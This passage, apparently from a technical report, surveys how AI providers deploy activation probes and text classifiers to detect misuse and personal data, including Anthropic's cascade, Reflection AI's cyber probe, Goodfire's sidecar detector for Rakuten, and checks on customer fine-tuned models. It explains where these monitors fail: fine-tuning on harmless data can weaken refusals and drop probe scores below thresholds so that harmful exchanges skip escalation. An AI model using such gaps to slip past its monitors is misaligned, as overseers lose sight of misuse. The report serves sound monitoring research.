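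This arrangement would change who can build a narrow monitor. Anthropic has the detectors, but the customer would have the traffic and would see which flags were false. To set a threshold using the customer's harmless messages, Anthropic would have to run the calibration inside the customer's storage or ask the customer to do it. The calibration is simple, so the obstacles are mainly contracts and access.

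### Google, OpenAI and Reflection AI

Google also runs misuse probes on live traffic, in versions of Gemini that the public uses. The experiments on Gemini by Kramár and colleagues contributed to these probes, and a separate Google group, the Gemini Introspection workstream, did much of the work of putting them into production. The probes read Gemini's own activations, so, like Anthropic's, they are specific to a particular model.

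OpenAI's monitor for biological threats has two tiers. The first, which OpenAI describes as "a fast, topical classifier model" (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues), checks whether the content is related to biology. If it is, a more expensive model examines it more closely. The first stage of Anthropic's system checks for attacks rather than topics.

That difference matters for customers with unusual traffic. A topic filter screens out nearly all of a general chatbot's messages, because few people ask about biology, but almost none of a biotechnology company's. Suppose the second tier uses 20% as much compute as the monitored model on each message it checks. If 2% of a general service's messages concern biology, the second tier adds 0.4% to total compute, but at a company where 90% do, it adds 18%. A first stage that looks for attacks would keep the added compute low for both, provided it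 doesn't flag ordinary biology as an attack.

Reflection AI has published the most detailed recent account of a single-purpose probe, which it trained to detect cyber misuse of its model Beam. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and carries a running summary of the conversation from token to token, so each score reflects earlier messages. Alfano and colleagues report that it caught 93.1% of harmful passages in sessions with AI agents, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general language model that read the text with the company's policy. The comparison favours the probe, which was trained for this task on labels written under the same policy. On isolated requests, Kimi K3 and the other language models were better than the probe at separating harmful from harmless ones at low false-positive rates.

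This probe was still improving at about a million labelled passages, although a few hundred labels were enough for a probe elsewhere. More than half of its training conversations came from real deployments, and these were harder than the synthetic ones. No single customer could supply that much data, so a probe of this kind has to be shared across customers, at least as a starting point.

Running a probe also slows the model's output. A small probe needs negligible computation, but the serving software has to hold back each word until the probe has scored it. With 64 users at once, sharing the model's four graphics chips with the probe cut output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first word from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth chip reduced the loss to 0.6%, but output per chip was then about 20% lower because there were five chips instead of four. Hundreds of different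 probes would make the scoring harder to schedule, even though they would still need little computation.

In a replay of recorded attacks on Beam, the probe lowered the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. At least one attack still succeeded for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, and the attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe.

The policy is fixed in the probe's weights. Alfano and colleagues hope to build probes that take, at run time, a description of what to detect, as policy-reading guard models already do. They also leave open whether their probe would work on other deployed systems.

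### A privacy detector for Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, uses a tool that is narrow in almost every respect. It finds personal data in messages to Rakuten's AI agents so that the company can remove it before processing the messages further. Goodfire, which specialises in the inner workings of AI models, built the tool with Rakuten's engineers and describes the work in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*.

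The detector doesn't read the model that answers the user. It reads a sidecar, a smaller model that processes the same message alongside the main one. For each message, the system takes these steps:

1. Llama 3.1 8B, the sidecar, reads the message in pieces of at most 128 tokens.
2. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns the activations from layer 12 into 32,768 features, only a few of them active.
3. A classifier uses the features to label each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

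The sidecar solves the problem of staleness. Duan's privacy probes degraded the most when their model was fine-tuned, but Rakuten can retrain or replace its main model as often as it likes because the sidecar stays the same. However, the sidecar requires extra computation. Running all of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 16 billion operations per token, or about 6 billion if the system stops at layer 12 of 32, while a probe on the main model would take almost none. A sidecar also can't show what the main model is about to do. That would matter a great deal for detecting deception, but it doesn't matter for detecting personal data, because an address is personal data whichever model processes it.

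Rakuten wanted to protect its customers' data, so Goodfire couldn't train on it and used synthetic messages in English and Japanese instead. Detectors built on SAE features lost much less accuracy on real messages than probes on the raw activations, including attention probes.

This is the best result for SAEs as detectors so far, and it conflicts with the experiments by Smith and colleagues and by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which plain probes usually did better. Goodfire suggests several possible reasons: the change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger, the SAE had fewer features than usual, the task was to label single tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the text was Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. The last reason has some support, since the SAE detectors didn't beat the plain probes on English text alone. Goodfire hasn't determined which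 of these reasons explain the result, so an SAE may not help with another company's task.

An SAE wasn't strictly necessary at Rakuten either. DeBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task, found as many items exactly as the SAE method did, and more at least partly. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning a small model is sometimes the better choice. It claims the SAE has the advantage of being reusable, because once the sidecar and the SAE are running, Rakuten can add a detector for another kind of content at almost no cost and without affecting the existing ones.

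Goodfire's detector cost about a tenth as much as asking GPT-5 Mini to find the personal data, and about a five-hundredth as much as asking Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 51% when asked to find the data itself, while the detector that read its activations had an F1 of 96%.

Even this narrow tool is partly general. Goodfire trained the sidecar and the SAE on ordinary web text in English and Japanese, so any company with customers who speak those languages could use them. Only the last classifier and the list of what counts as personal data are specific to the task.

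### Models that customers fine-tune

Fable and Mythos share their weights, and Rakuten's detector does not use the main model's weights. When a customer fine-tunes a model, however, its weights change, and for these models the large providers have relied mainly on checking the data and the text.

When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it screened customers' training data with its moderation tool and a system based on GPT-4. For GPT-4o a year later, it also ran automated safety tests on the fine-tuned models. Microsoft's Azure service also scanned the training data, then held simulated conversations with the fine-tuned model and blocked its release if too many replies were harmful.

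The second check, which uses simulated conversations, matters more because a customer can weaken a model's refusals by training it on harmless data, and a scan of that data would find nothing wrong. These conversations could reveal the weakened refusals if they cover the right subjects, but they test the model, not its monitor.

While a fine-tuned model is in use, the cloud platforms' standard filters read only text, so they need no refitting. By 2025 customers could already adjust these filters in several ways:

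| Platform | What a customer could change | Which choice that is |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini models | how readily filters block categories such as harassment | threshold |
| Amazon Bedrock | filter strength, and forbidden topics described in words | threshold and policy |
| Microsoft Azure | filter strength, and new categories trained from the customer's examples | threshold and detector |

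These platforms use the same detector for all customers by default and let customers adapt the parts that are easy to change. The exception is Microsoft's trained categories, which add to the general filters instead of replacing them.

In the European Union, legal responsibility for a fine-tuned model depends on how much compute the fine-tuning used. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company counts as the provider of a modified general-purpose model if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would mean fine-tuning all its weights on more than 5 trillion. Hardly any customers come close, so most don't take on a model provider's duties, although they may have other duties for the products they build.

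Compute is a poor guide to how much a model's safety has changed. A short training run like those in Cao and colleagues' experiments can weaken a model's refusals without coming near the compute threshold, and the customer may not notice. The original provider is better placed to detect the change, at least if it hosts the variant, because it can run stored prompts through the model before and after the run.

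It is much less clear whether providers do this for their activation monitors. Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI all tested their probes on their own models. Cunningham and colleagues refitted their probe when they moved from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, but neither they nor Alfano and colleagues discuss a customer's fine-tuned copy. A provider might refit the probe for each copy, reset only its threshold, or leave it unchanged and rely on the text classifier behind it. The last option is risky in a cascade like Anthropic's. If fine-tuning lowers the probe's scores for harmful exchanges below the threshold, those exchanges will never reach the second stage, and the provider could mistake the fall in escalations for a fall in harmful requests.

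OpenAI will gradually have less of this problem as it winds down its fine-tuning service.
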